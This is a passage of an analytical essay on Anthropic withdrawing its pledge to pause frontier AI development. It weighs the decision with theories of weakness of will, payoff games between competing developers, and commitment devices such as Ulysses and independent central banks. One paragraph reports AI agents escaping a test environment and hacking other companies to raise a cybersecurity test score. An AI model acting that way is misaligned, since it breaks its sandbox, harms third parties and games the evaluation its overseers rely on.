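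The argument that the safeguards were unattainable is weaker. Anthropic says it recognized from the beginning that it probably couldn't achieve some of them alone. Karnofsky says he already thought this about security against states, if powerful AI arrived very soon. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Habryka recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that such security was unachievable and that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He says they answered that he lacked the expertise to judge and should defer to the company's security chief. More importantly, a promise to pause if the safeguards aren't ready is meant for exactly this situation, so the fact that they won't be ready can't be a sufficient reason to withdraw it.

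The prospect of government help did worsen after 2023. Karnofsky notes that companies introduced scaling policies when the chances of strict regulation seemed about as good as they have ever been. The later decline was new information since Anthropic made its promise, and it undermined part of the promise's purpose. But Karnofsky writes that the poor outlook was "not a very recent update" and denies that it prompted the revision. Anthropic's announcement, however, lists the political climate as one of three causes of the problem.

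Even if the outlook had been poor for some time, that doesn't explain why the company repeated its promise in May 2025 and withdrew it nine months later. By the time it withdrew the promise, it was finding AI R&D-4 difficult to rule out. Karnofsky's innocent explanation for the timing is that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and the process took a year, though he wishes it had been much faster. This makes it less likely that he invented his reasons when the promise became hard to keep. It is weaker evidence of why the people with the final say agreed when they did, and Karnofsky notes that people give different accounts of what changed.

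The pressure on risk assessment is harder to classify. Anthropic did learn something, which was how strong the temptation was. A dieter who catches himself misreading the scales could give up the diet or ask somebody else to read them. Anthropic mostly did the equivalent of giving up the diet. Karnofsky replies that outside reviewers would greatly influence a company's reputation, that there is almost no experience with such reviews, and that truly independent reviewers are hard to find. Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the organizations best placed to do the work. These are fair reasons to start slowly, but the company could have kept the pause while it found reviewers.

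Later events fit his claim that companies are franker when less depends on the answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes only that catastrophic harm from one kind of undetected misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company decided in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. It is impossible to know whether the company would have been as frank under the old rules.

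Karnofsky's claim about motivation relies heavily on Anthropic's work against jailbreaks, which it did while the old policy was in force. He thinks most of the motivation came from knowing the leadership supported the goal, but the threat of having to hold back a model may have helped too. Habryka doubts this work was such a success, because he thinks anyone can break through any model's safeguards with about ten hours of effort, though he admits he hasn't studied the question much. The first results from the Roadmap are encouraging. Anthropic launched its planned research into unconventional security methods by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it also finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early, after expecting to succeed with "moderate confidence". But Anthropic chose these goals itself, so it could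 have chosen ones it expected to meet.

Anthropic had good reasons to redesign its policy, but most of them didn't require it to drop its pledge to pause. The case for dropping the pledge rests mainly on the belief that pausing alone would achieve little while rivals carried on. Under version 1.0, ordinary competition wasn't an excuse, so competitive pressure seems to be part of what the company had resolved to withstand. By version 2.0, the company had openly made its promise depend on competitors, which makes dropping it easier to defend.

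According to Holton's footnote on false premises, even a mistaken conviction can excuse the company if it was sincere and not a rationalization. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, says Karnofsky's comments on the policy have been consistent for years, so the excuse probably applies to him. Anthropic's directors may have had other reasons.

### What the critics accept

Many of the critics agree that Anthropic shouldn't have kept the old policy. Mowshowitz writes that almost nobody wants the company to pause just because it once said it would, if pausing doesn't make sense. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable and thinks Anthropic should never have published it. Both think the company should still face consequences for breaking its word, even if it was right to do so.

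Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do. Mowshowitz replies that, if so, developers should commit to more, because each commitment gives lawmakers something to copy. He also doubts that public goals will motivate a company as strongly as the threat of having to stop. Finally, he thinks that a company that blames a lack of political will should have spent years calling loudly for regulation, and that Anthropic's leaders did not do so.

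Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to claim its models added little to the danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return. They prefer the last option because they would rather see a company admit its limits than hold on to promises it won't act on. They also value the Risk Reports, since models can be dangerous inside a company before release, and no other leading developer explained its decisions in such a structured way.

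They worry that Anthropic has lost a credible way to signal that it thinks the danger is serious. A pause would have done this, and they don't expect the same effect from a report that admits to unacceptable risk but defends releasing the model anyway. This loss worries them less than it worries others, because they had never thought the company likely to pause. They also fear that other developers will weaken their policies without adding anything in exchange. And because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, it will mostly be "grading its own homework".

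They suggest some promises that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as a minimum budget or number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. The company might also have kept a smaller version of the pause, such as a fixed delay after a model crosses a threshold. This would have been a much smaller sacrifice than waiting years for security that may not be possible, and the company could have kept the promise whatever its rivals did.

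### People who relied on the old wording

Holton's test is about resolutions, which people make to themselves, but Anthropic's policy was also addressed to others. If Chip resolves to run every day and stops because of his knees, nobody else loses anything. But if a friend has moved across town to train with him, he owes her at least an early warning, however bad his knees are.

Some people took jobs at Anthropic or supported it partly because of the policy, and other companies modelled their own policies on it. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding, even though the policy had an escape clause, and "failed to correct that impression". Karnofsky concedes that the impression was easy to get and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

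After the rewrite, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies risks from AI, argued that the company and its staff had used the apparent strength of the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict rules. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted much of this. He wrote that the early policy and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement, including his own. He disagreed about regulation, because he thought the voluntary commitments were meant to show that such rules worked so that governments could make them law.

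Anthropic could have given people more warning. Karnofsky was pressing for the change by February 2025, yet three months later the company published version 2.2 with its "public commitment" intact. Someone deciding that autumn whether to work there would have wanted to know that the person who would write the next version hoped to remove it. Under version 3.4, the company still only has to publish a revision by the day it takes effect. Six months' notice would leave Anthropic free to change its mind and give everyone else time to respond.

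Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a commitment. He accepts that there should be some friction, but less than he encountered. This is sensible for an internal plan, but it removes most of the reason for making promises to outsiders. If a company may drop a commitment whenever it has a good argument, outsiders can learn little more from the commitment than what the company currently thinks best.

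### A delay without a duty

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to allow more time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No security incident had forced the delay, and Amodei said that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones.

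This is the best evidence so far that Anthropic dropped the rule but kept its purpose. The company made a real sacrifice for much the same reasons the old policy gave for pausing, though the new one didn't require it to. But outsiders could not have demanded the six weeks and cannot easily tell whether they were enough.

Amodei still opposes longer pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a kind of if-then commitment, but only the company can say when the condition is met.

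In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Two days after Amodei's disclosure, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a pause lasting years, which Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, would have been many times longer than that gap, and Anthropic would have lost its place at the frontier.

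## The view that competition leaves a developer no choice

Many people at AI companies think that a developer that pauses alone gives up its place at the frontier and gains almost nothing, because the total risk from AI depends on everyone who builds it. If one company stops, the others will still build the dangerous models, and a company that cared about safety will have less money, fewer researchers and less influence over what happens next. Anthropic makes this argument in its current policy, warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

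When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

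These remarks combine two claims that lead to different diagnoses. If a lone pause would do no good, the developer has a reason to drop its promise, and doing so may be a reasonable revision. If a lone pause would do some good but the developer couldn't survive it, the developer has an excuse. Kaplan's words fit the first claim better. Gao's fit neither very well, because they describe unwillingness to stop rather than inability.

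### What a lone pause would achieve

The claim that a lone pause achieves nothing is more plausible for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival already sells a model that will help a terrorist with a weapon, a second unguarded model adds little danger, because the terrorist needs only one. But each additional model adds to the danger that one will escape its developer's control. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies each run a model with a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 9.75 percent, and it falls to 5 percent if one company stops.

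A leading developer also affects how fast its rivals move. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. If they are right, a leader that slowed down would also slow its rivals a little, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates of the effect of short delays, modelled by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its main training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. If Anthropic consistently waited 14 days before using each new model for research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and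 that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short pause by one company therefore gives the world very little extra time, though the company may still use its six weeks to make its own model safer.

### Three games

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all AI developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Lawfare explains this as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party thinks it does better by defecting. Each developer could also believe it was more careful than its competitors and conclude that it in particular should keep going, which made a pause less likely.

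Whether a promise can fix this depends on what each company would gain by racing, and fairly small differences in that gain can change the answer. The table uses invented payoffs for a cautious developer and a rival, who each choose whether to pause or race. A higher number is better for the company that gets it, and each payoff includes that company's own interest in avoiding a catastrophe.

| Outcome for a company | Prisoner's dilemma (either company) | Assurance game (either company) | Determined rival (the rival only) |
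|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It pauses alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Against the determined rival, the cautious developer has the same payoffs as in the assurance game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by pausing. The cautious developer could promise to pause if the rival does. A rival that believed this would expect 3 from pausing and 1 from racing, so it would pause. But it has little reason to believe the promise, because once it has paused, the developer can get 4 by racing. The promise helps only if there is a large enough penalty for breaking it, such as a fine of more than 1, and if each company can check what the other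 is doing.

In the assurance game, racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the winner would still have to live with a model it can't control. Each company would rather pause if the other does, and would race only out of fear that the other will. Pausing has the higher expected payoff if a company thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to pause. At 60 percent, for example, pausing is worth 1.8 on average (0.6 × 3) and racing 1.6 (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1). A conditional promise works well in this game because neither company gains by breaking it once it has seen the other pause.

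The determined rival prefers a race to a joint pause. It may think the danger is exaggerated, or it may be behind and see a race as its only way to win. If the cautious developer pauses, the rival gets 4 by racing and 1 by pausing. If the cautious developer races, the rival gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. The rival therefore races in either case, and the cautious developer can't change this by promising to pause if the rival does, because the rival gets only 1 from a joint pause and 2 from a race. Since the cautious developer then gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, it races too. To change this outcome, governments would have to change the rival's payoffs, for instance by imposing a penalty of more than 3 for racing.

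In all these games, the cautious developer does worse by pausing alone than by racing with everyone else. The collective action argument amounts to this assumption about payoffs, which is open to dispute. If a lone pause were worth 1.5 to the developer, say because it removed one of two possible sources of catastrophe, it should pause even if its rival never will.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry's situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky strongly disagrees, and doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that if one developer paused alone, some companies not far behind the frontier, which he doesn't name, would see the pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning".

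This observation doesn't settle which game the developers are in, because a rival in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a lone pause, which would raise its payoff from 1 to 4. Karnofsky's view makes more sense if he means that these companies are determined rivals, who wouldn't want even a *joint* pause. He accepts that this could change. He also says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like an alternative, so he is open to cooperating and objects only to an unconditional promise to stop.

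### Whether competition excuses

A developer might promise to pause, still think it should, and race anyway because everyone else is racing. On Pettit's account, the developer might not be akratic if market pressure is one of the "mesmerising external forces" that he excludes from normal conditions.

That would widen the exception a great deal. Anthropic spent a year drafting its new policy and arguing about it internally, which mesmerized people don't do. Competition is also normal for nearly every company. If it made conditions abnormal, hardly any company could be akratic, and Pettit wants to show that groups can be. His exception seems to fit something closer to panic, as when a rival's surprise launch leads executives to approve whatever someone puts in front of them.

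On the standard view, weakness of will depends instead on how hard the pressure was to resist, and in 2026 developers resisted it several times. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic then stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

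Anthropic had made two smaller sacrifices before the six-week delay that Amodei announced on November 30. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently held back new models until it could improve its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). They had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, but the rise suggests that investors did not think the delay would ruin the company.

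So competition might excuse a developer that refuses to pause for a year, but not one that refuses to pause for a few weeks. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead even of Chinese models, so a company that stopped for a year would very likely lose its place. But Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, so it would probably lose the lead long before a year's pause threatened its existence.

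Silver's version of the test is whether the agent could *reasonably* have resisted. That depends both on what it could survive and on what one can fairly ask of it. It seems fair to ask more of a company that used the promise to recruit people than of one that never made the promise.

Developers also chose to enter the race. If Chip had resolved to give up chocolate and then taken a job in a chocolate factory, the difficulty of avoiding chocolate would be a weak excuse for eating it. Amodei writes that he was haunted early on by the question of whether to work on AI at all, and he went on to co-found a company at the frontier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's rivals can cite that speed as their reason for not slowing down, just as Anthropic cites theirs. Anthropic thus produces a fair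 amount of the competitive pressure it faces, which makes it awkward to call that pressure external on Pettit's test.

This weakens the excuse but does not eliminate it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that declining to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. If he is right, joining the race was a good decision, and it would be harsh to blame the company for all of its consequences. Similarly, a doctor who volunteers during an epidemic can still offer exhaustion as an excuse for mistakes.

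But Anthropic's first policy already had an escape clause in case rivals were reckless, so the company knew when it made the commitment that competition might tempt it to break that promise, and it could have promised less.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic now makes smaller promises, which appear in an appendix about competitors. The two strongest promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

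The first situation applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic is thus promising to pause alone, but only while its lead lasts, and leads in this industry are short. Clear evidence about rivals' unreleased models will also be hard to get. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its best judgement.

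*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical case in which the clause applies. Anthropic has a two-month lead when its researchers find they can no longer show that a new model is safe. The company loses perhaps $2 billion in market value each day, or about $120 billion over the two months. Under that pressure, it probably tries the cheapest fixes before it stops any training runs. The rise in its shares on November 30 suggests that the loss could be much smaller, although investors might react differently to an alarm than to a precaution.

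The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or are close to having them, can make the same strong argument about safety. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does. This kind of conditional promise works in an assurance game, but one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five did would be 33 percent.

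Anthropic makes a weaker promise for cases where one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost. It will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but won't necessarily delay anything.

It isn't clear whether the first two promises apply yet. Anthropic decided in November that it had met the research threshold, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company says it doesn't think the model has met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", as Zinner reports. But the promise about having a lead also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

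Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to use competition as an excuse without disclosing it. Anthropic may conclude that the risk from the whole industry is high but go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must then publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than just the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, as is normal.

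The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more like Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI may relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

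Being slightly more careful than the least careful company is a low standard, so the strength of the commitment depends almost entirely on the judgement about overall risk. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that a second model adds little to the danger from terrorists who can already use the first. It would be much harder to conclude this about models that might escape control, because each such model adds to the risk.

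### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, employees of several leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". But they say each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the whole frontier.

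The signatories include Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI's superalignment team in 2024, signed as an employee of Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. By one count that Mowshowitz quotes, almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed on the first day, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and its DeepMind unit. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

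Nobody who signed promised to slow down. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger, and that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it allowed people who disagree about how serious the danger is to sign.

The endorsements are some evidence about which game the developers are in. A determined rival has no use for tools that would make a joint slowdown possible, so OpenAI's support suggests that it isn't one, or at least that it doesn't want to be seen as one. Endorsements are easy to give, and Karnofsky never said which companies he had in mind. Still, in February he could reasonably doubt that Anthropic's main competitors would discuss a joint slowdown, and by August that doubt was harder to justify.

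The tools matter most if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, where a conditional promise is worthless unless the other side can check it. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, which he considers the key to verifying any agreement about pace. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. According to Johnson, it has since brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Their access could let Anthropic prove to its rivals that it has paused, but it won't show Anthropic whether its rivals have paused.

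The other two steps in Amodei's plan are agreement among companies in democratic countries, and then agreement with authoritarian governments. He says some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them.

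Lifland agrees that one country can't make the risk very small by itself, because he thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. But he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky, who judges in advance that some rivals would exploit a pause. Lifland would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

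Anthropic's six-week delay could be a very small version of that experiment. According to Johnson, Amodei suggested that the company meant the delay to nudge other developers towards calling for a larger halt, but wouldn't hold back alone while competitors passed it by. If one of them announces a similar delay before January, Anthropic will find it harder to say that a pause only helps its rivals. If none does, that won't prove much, since six weeks gives them little time to respond.

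## What makes a commitment bind in advance

A developer that expects competition to tempt it can supplement its resolve with a commitment device, an arrangement made now that penalizes or prevents a later change of course. The standard example comes from Homer.

### Ulysses and the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. *The intimate contest for self-command*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), opens with the passage in which Ulysses is told to stop his crew's ears with wax and, if he wants to listen himself, to have them tie him up on board. When he later orders the crew to release him, they refuse. Spinoza, whom Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), pointed out that Ulysses thanked his men afterwards, and compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore even a royal command if it breaks established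 law.

Ulysses doesn't try to be strong-willed. He expects his resolve to fail and arranges for that not to matter.

Being tied to the mast made it impossible for Ulysses to give in to the Sirens. Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, also describes devices that punish or delay giving in without preventing it. At a clinic in Denver, cocaine addicts could write a letter incriminating themselves and agree that the clinic would send it if a random test found cocaine. One doctor addressed his to the state medical board and asked it to revoke his licence. Some savings plans pay out only some time after the saver asks, so savers can still withdraw money for a good reason but not on impulse.

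Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) gives a milder example. If Schelling knows he will want to watch a late film and would rather not, he asks for a hotel room without a television, and would even pay extra for it. He is trying to frustrate a wish he expects to have later, whereas people ordinarily plan to satisfy such wishes.

Krzysztof Pelc (2026) writes in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, that he often discusses with his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling discusses a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith burn the stump of his leg to close the wound, and they hold him down anyway. Schelling thinks they were right, although Ahab fully understood the medical consequences. People usually side with the earlier self, he says, because they will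 have to explain themselves to that self tomorrow. But he admits that he isn't impartial, because he writes only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed never argues its case.

It is even less obvious for a company than for a person that the earlier self is the wiser one. The people who write a safety policy may be calmer than those who later want to change it, but they also know less about the models. If Ulysses, tied to the mast, saw a rock that nobody else had seen, he couldn't warn his crew, because they had wax in their ears and would take his shouting for madness.

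### Giving up options to influence others

People also bind themselves to change what others do. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, she may hold out for nearly that much. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would then lose money at any higher price, and if the seller can see this, she has to accept $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling claims more generally that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

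The buyer could get the same result by sending an agent whose board has authorized at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. He could also stake his reputation by announcing his limit publicly, but this works only if others will learn both what he promised and what he paid.

### Promises that do their work early

A government can have trouble keeping to its plans even if nothing tempts it away from the public interest. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be better not to build houses. If the government could convince people that it would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But people know that once houses exist, the government's best option will be to protect them, so they build there and the government then builds the dams.

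Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment equals its natural rate plus a constant times the difference between expected and actual inflation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the natural rate is 5 percent and the constant is 0.5. If everyone expects no inflation and the government then creates 4 percent, unemployment falls to 3 percent (5 − 0.5 × 4). But workers and employers can predict that the government will want to create inflation. If they expect 4 percent and set wages to match, unemployment stays at 5 percent and prices rise anyway. Everyone would be better off if the government could credibly promise zero inflation, but if people believed the promise, the government would have a reason to break it.

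A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best one at the start but is no longer preferred when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause, since the policymaker considers the whole future at every step. But by the time the policymaker acts, people have already made decisions based on what they expected, so the policymaker has no reason to count how expectations of today's choice influenced those decisions. The problem doesn't require a conflict of interests either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it arises even if all households are identical.

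A promise to pause can have the same structure. By the time the company has to decide whether to pause, it has already received most of the promise's benefits, because researchers who joined because of it have worked there for years and legislators have already waited. A developer that cares as much about the future as the present might then judge that continuing to race is best. It wouldn't be akratic, because it would be doing what it judged best at each point, but outsiders would have been foolish to rely on its promise.

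Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everybody can see when a policymaker departs from them, and suggest making the rules hard and slow to change except in an emergency. For example, Congress could pass monetary policy rules that take effect only after two years. Elster thinks delays can't solve this kind of credibility problem for an individual. They can help a government, because workers who renegotiate their pay every year have time to adjust to a change announced two years ahead. Notice from an AI developer would help in a similar way, though a researcher couldn't get back the years already spent at the company.

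### A penalty for not pausing

A developer may also be short-sighted. Many psychologists think people discount the future hyperbolically, so that a benefit *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full value. This gives the present a special advantage over every later date, so people can switch between two options merely because time passes. Elster cites Saint Augustine, who prayed for chastity but asked God to delay it. Economists usually assume instead that people discount at a steady rate, so that the benefit counts for *r*ᵗ of its full value, with *r* slightly below 1. Someone who discounts this way never makes such a switch.

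This invented example uses a simpler version in which anything in the future counts for half its value. A developer that pauses loses 10 at the time and gains 15 later. When the company plans ahead, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so it values the pause at +2.5 (7.5 − 5). When the time comes, the loss counts in full and the gain still counts for half, so it values the pause at −2.5 (7.5 − 10). The company would therefore sincerely promise to pause, then decide not to when the time came.

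An immediate penalty of more than 2.5 for carrying on would make the company pause as planned. The company should welcome such a penalty while it is planning, since it prefers to pause and expects never to incur the penalty. But the penalty only works if the company has no easier way to avoid it than pausing. If rewriting the policy brings only bad publicity, equivalent to a penalty of 1, the company will rewrite it, and even a penalty of 100 for breaking the old version will make no difference.

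The penalty can also be too large. Suppose the pause turns out to bring only 4, perhaps because a rival has already released a similar model. The table compares this case with the original and with a third in which all the stakes are doubled.

| Value of pausing | It costs 10 and brings 15 | It costs 10 and brings 4 | It costs 20 and brings 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned ahead | +2.5 | −3 | +5 |
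| When the time comes | −2.5 | −8 | −5 |
| Without discounting | +5 | −6 | +10 |

If the pause brings only 4, a company facing a penalty below 8 can break its pledge, which is the right decision even without discounting. A penalty above 8 forces it to pause and lose 6. If only the first two cases are possible, and the second has probability *p*, the higher penalty gives the company an expected value of 5(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 5 − 11*p*. With no penalty, the company never pauses and gets 0, so the higher penalty is better than none only if *p* is below 5/11, or about 45 percent.

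A penalty of 4 leads to the right decision in the first two cases. The company pauses when pausing brings 15, and when pausing would lose it 6, it pays the 4 instead. But in the third case it would also pay the 4 and carry on, even though that pause is the most valuable of the three. A fixed penalty is the same whether a pause has become pointless or just more tempting to skip. A penalty of 6 would lead to the right decision in all three cases, but nobody could choose it without knowing these numbers in advance.

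Elster describes people who face the same trade-off. Norway once offered drug users a hospital treatment that they could enter freely but not leave for three weeks. Someone who feared an emergency at work might have refused it, because the staff would have treated even a genuine reason to leave as an excuse. At the convention that drafted the US constitution, one delegate said that he hated paper money but wouldn't forbid it, because the country might not have been able to fight the last war under such a ban. Karnofsky's objection to a strict duty to pause is similar. A rule strict enough to stop a company from acting on any excuse will also stop it from acting on good reasons.

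### Whether a group can tie itself up

Elster made the comparison with Ulysses famous, but he came to doubt that it fits groups. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he suggested that societies bind themselves through independent central banks and regular elections. He later decided that he had taken this idea too seriously, partly because of the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks Seip's claim is extreme but probably closer to the truth than the opposite view.

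The French constitution of 1791, for example, barred the king from moving troops to within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The king had threatened the assembly with his army two years earlier, and he had no part in writing the rule. Similarly, if 51 percent of a constitutional assembly want to protect property and fear that they will soon be outnumbered, they can require a 67 percent majority for any later change. In both cases, the group that makes the rule is constraining other people, not itself.

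Elster's other worry is that societies may have no outside party to bind them. A person can hand control to a bank or a clinic, but a society can turn only to international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. In the 1980s, China's leaders may well have wanted to promise farmers that they could keep their land and profits. But the leaders held all the power, so they couldn't stop themselves from interfering later, and farmers often spent their earnings on luxuries instead of investing them. Elster also points out that a divided person usually has a part that makes long-term plans for the whole, whereas no group in a society has a natural right to do so.

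These doubts apply unevenly to companies. Seip's remark fits them quite well, because those who write a safety policy mostly bind other people, including their own successors. But a company has a board entitled to plan for the whole company, and there are plenty of outsiders to whom it can hand control. Elster himself gives the example of a firm that may want to promise to lay off its newest workers first, because secure workers stay longer and become more productive. Workers won't believe this promise, since in a crisis the firm would rather dismiss its least productive people. The promise becomes credible if the firm accepts a union that can enforce the rule.

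Elster also separates whether a rule restrains people from why they adopted it. This matters for developers whose sincerity is in doubt. A strict policy that outsiders can enforce will bind a company even if the company published it purely for the goodwill. If a company can rewrite its policy overnight, only its own resolve holds it to that policy, even if it adopted the policy sincerely.

### Independent central banks

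The usual institutional answer to time inconsistency is to give monetary policy to a central bank that the government can't instruct. An alternative is to write a rule into law, but Elster argues that a simple rule, such as never increasing the money supply, would be too inflexible, and one that covered every contingency would be impossibly complex. An independent bank can respond to events, and its decision-makers aren't trying to win the next election. The economist John Kay compares Gordon Brown, the chancellor who gave the Bank of England its independence in 1997, to Ulysses, and the bank's monetary policy committee to his deaf crew.

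Countries protect their central banks from political interference to different degrees. The Czech Republic put its bank's independence in the constitution. In Norway, the government could instruct the bank but had to tell parliament, which made interference politically difficult but not illegal. Taking powers away from a central bank can even help protect it. If the law forbids it to finance the government's deficit, ministers have less reason to pressure it.

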